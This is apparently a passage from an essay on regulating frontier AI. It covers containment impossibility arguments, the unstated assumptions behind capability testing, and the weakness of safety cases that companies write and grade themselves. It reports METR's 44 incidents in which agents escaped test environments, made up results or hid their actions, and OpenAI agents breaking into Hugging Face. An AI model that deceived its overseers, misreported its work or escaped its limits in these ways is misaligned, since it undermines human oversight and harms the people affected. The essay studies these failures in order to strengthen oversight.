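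Nuclear plants rely on separate equipment to take over when software fails. Unlike a stuck valve, an attacker or a capable model might search for a way around the backup system, so the layers of protection around an AI model are more likely to fail together.

Governments license dangerous technologies in these industries on evidence short of proof, but that does not mean the evidence about frontier models is good enough yet. A regulator following their example would ask for what makes weaker evidence acceptable there, such as reports of failures, a way to stop use, and protections that fail independently of one another.

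### From impossibility to risk management

Some writers accept the mathematical impossibility results and recommend managing the risk. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. She argues that this is impossible for a superintelligent AI that improves itself.

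In part of her argument, Haider uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. She imagines an AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. This AI must design a more powerful successor, but it cannot fully predict the successor's actions or prove in general that the successor's reasoning is reliable. Haider concludes that people can verify the safety of such systems only with some probability.

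Like Rice's theorem, Löb's leaves room for narrower guarantees, such as a proof that the successor cannot send data outside a building.

Haider recommends giving up on complete control, accepting "a small but non-zero error rate", and focusing on detecting and correcting harmful behaviour through monitoring, human oversight and, where it helps, formal verification. Other advocates of risk management would add layers of defence and an explicit budget for the remaining risk.

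The impossibility results show that the error rate cannot always be zero. This is consistent with one failure in a billion and with one in two, so the claim that monitoring and oversight can make the rate small enough needs separate evidence.

Tamlyn Hunt starts from similar premises but calls for a pause, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would exploit any gap. Haider and Hunt disagree about whether people could keep the danger to a manageable level, and no theorem settles that. Haider considers superintelligence the greatest existential risk from AI, but her recommendation is also harder to defend for superintelligence than for current models. When a current model fails, its developer can usually learn from the mistake and change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

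### Assumptions that nobody has justified

Barnett and Thiergart object that developers who rely on tests leave many of their assumptions unstated. For an existing model, they list three: that evaluators have considered every important threat, that the proxies used in testing are valid, and that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, but find it much harder to see how developers could justify them when the danger is an AI acting on its own.

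Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. Evaluators must track everything that improves a model, including data, training methods and computing power, and predict what those improvements will do. A forecaster could earn trust by being right repeatedly, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may be few generations of models before one is dangerous.

They propose that developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, and that outside experts review them. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers. Without adequate justification, a test result would support no conclusions about abilities beyond the test. They would still run the tests, because the results are useful even then.

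METR tried something similar in private when it evaluated GPT-5, giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This partly answers the objection, since an evaluator can ask about an assumption it cannot test. But the evaluator must then rely on the company's honesty, and outside experts cannot challenge the answers because they never see them.

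Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". If nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous AI, that rule would halt development of any system it covered, even one that passed every test. Many supporters of testing would reject that outcome. A regulator who demanded weaker justification could let development continue, but would accept a larger chance that the tests had missed something. The required level of confidence therefore determines whether the rule works mainly as a testing mandate or as a pause.

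### Too few failures to count

A drug regulator can estimate the risk of liver damage because researchers have recorded many cases. No frontier model has caused the kind of catastrophe that testing laws aim to prevent, so nobody can calculate how often such catastrophes happen. If a safety case puts the chance at one in a million, that precise figure may be a guess.

Evaluators can respond by studying smaller failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and some made up results or tried to hide what they had done. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would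 be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

The 44 incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents attempted or how many incidents went unnoticed. They are more useful for finding causes. If investigators found that a certain kind of training reward led agents to break out of tests, a developer could change the reward and address the problem directly in a safety case. Aviation investigators learn from near misses in the same way. But an explanation that holds for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

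Evaluators can also make claims that do not require a failure rate. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments assessed what agents could do against a company's defences in February and March 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This does not refute METR's conclusion, which covered earlier agents and a different kind of failure, but it suggests that regulators should give a safety case an expiry date and require a new one when the models or defences change.

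### Companies that write their own cases

The developer usually knows the most about a model and also has the most to gain from its release. Transformer described OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.5 as a private company "grading its own homework". *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that companies often do not explain their reasoning, and that nothing holds them accountable if they test badly or misinterpret the results. It adds that outside evaluations sometimes find stronger capabilities than the companies' own.

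A formal safety case does not remove this conflict of interest. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had produced the paperwork without seriously looking for reasons they might be wrong.

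Supporters of safety cases reply that the developer should write the case because it has the necessary knowledge, and that outsiders should then look for flaws in it. METR took the outsider's role for Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It received the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees. In its review, METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on private evidence.

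This is a much better check than a few days of typing questions into a model. It still depends on the company's cooperation, and the public may see only part of the result. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the published version left out some findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

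Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers and competitors. A law could protect those details and still give a regulator the complete case. It could also let the reviewer publish a conclusion without the company's permission, even if the reviewer found the evidence too weak to support the release.
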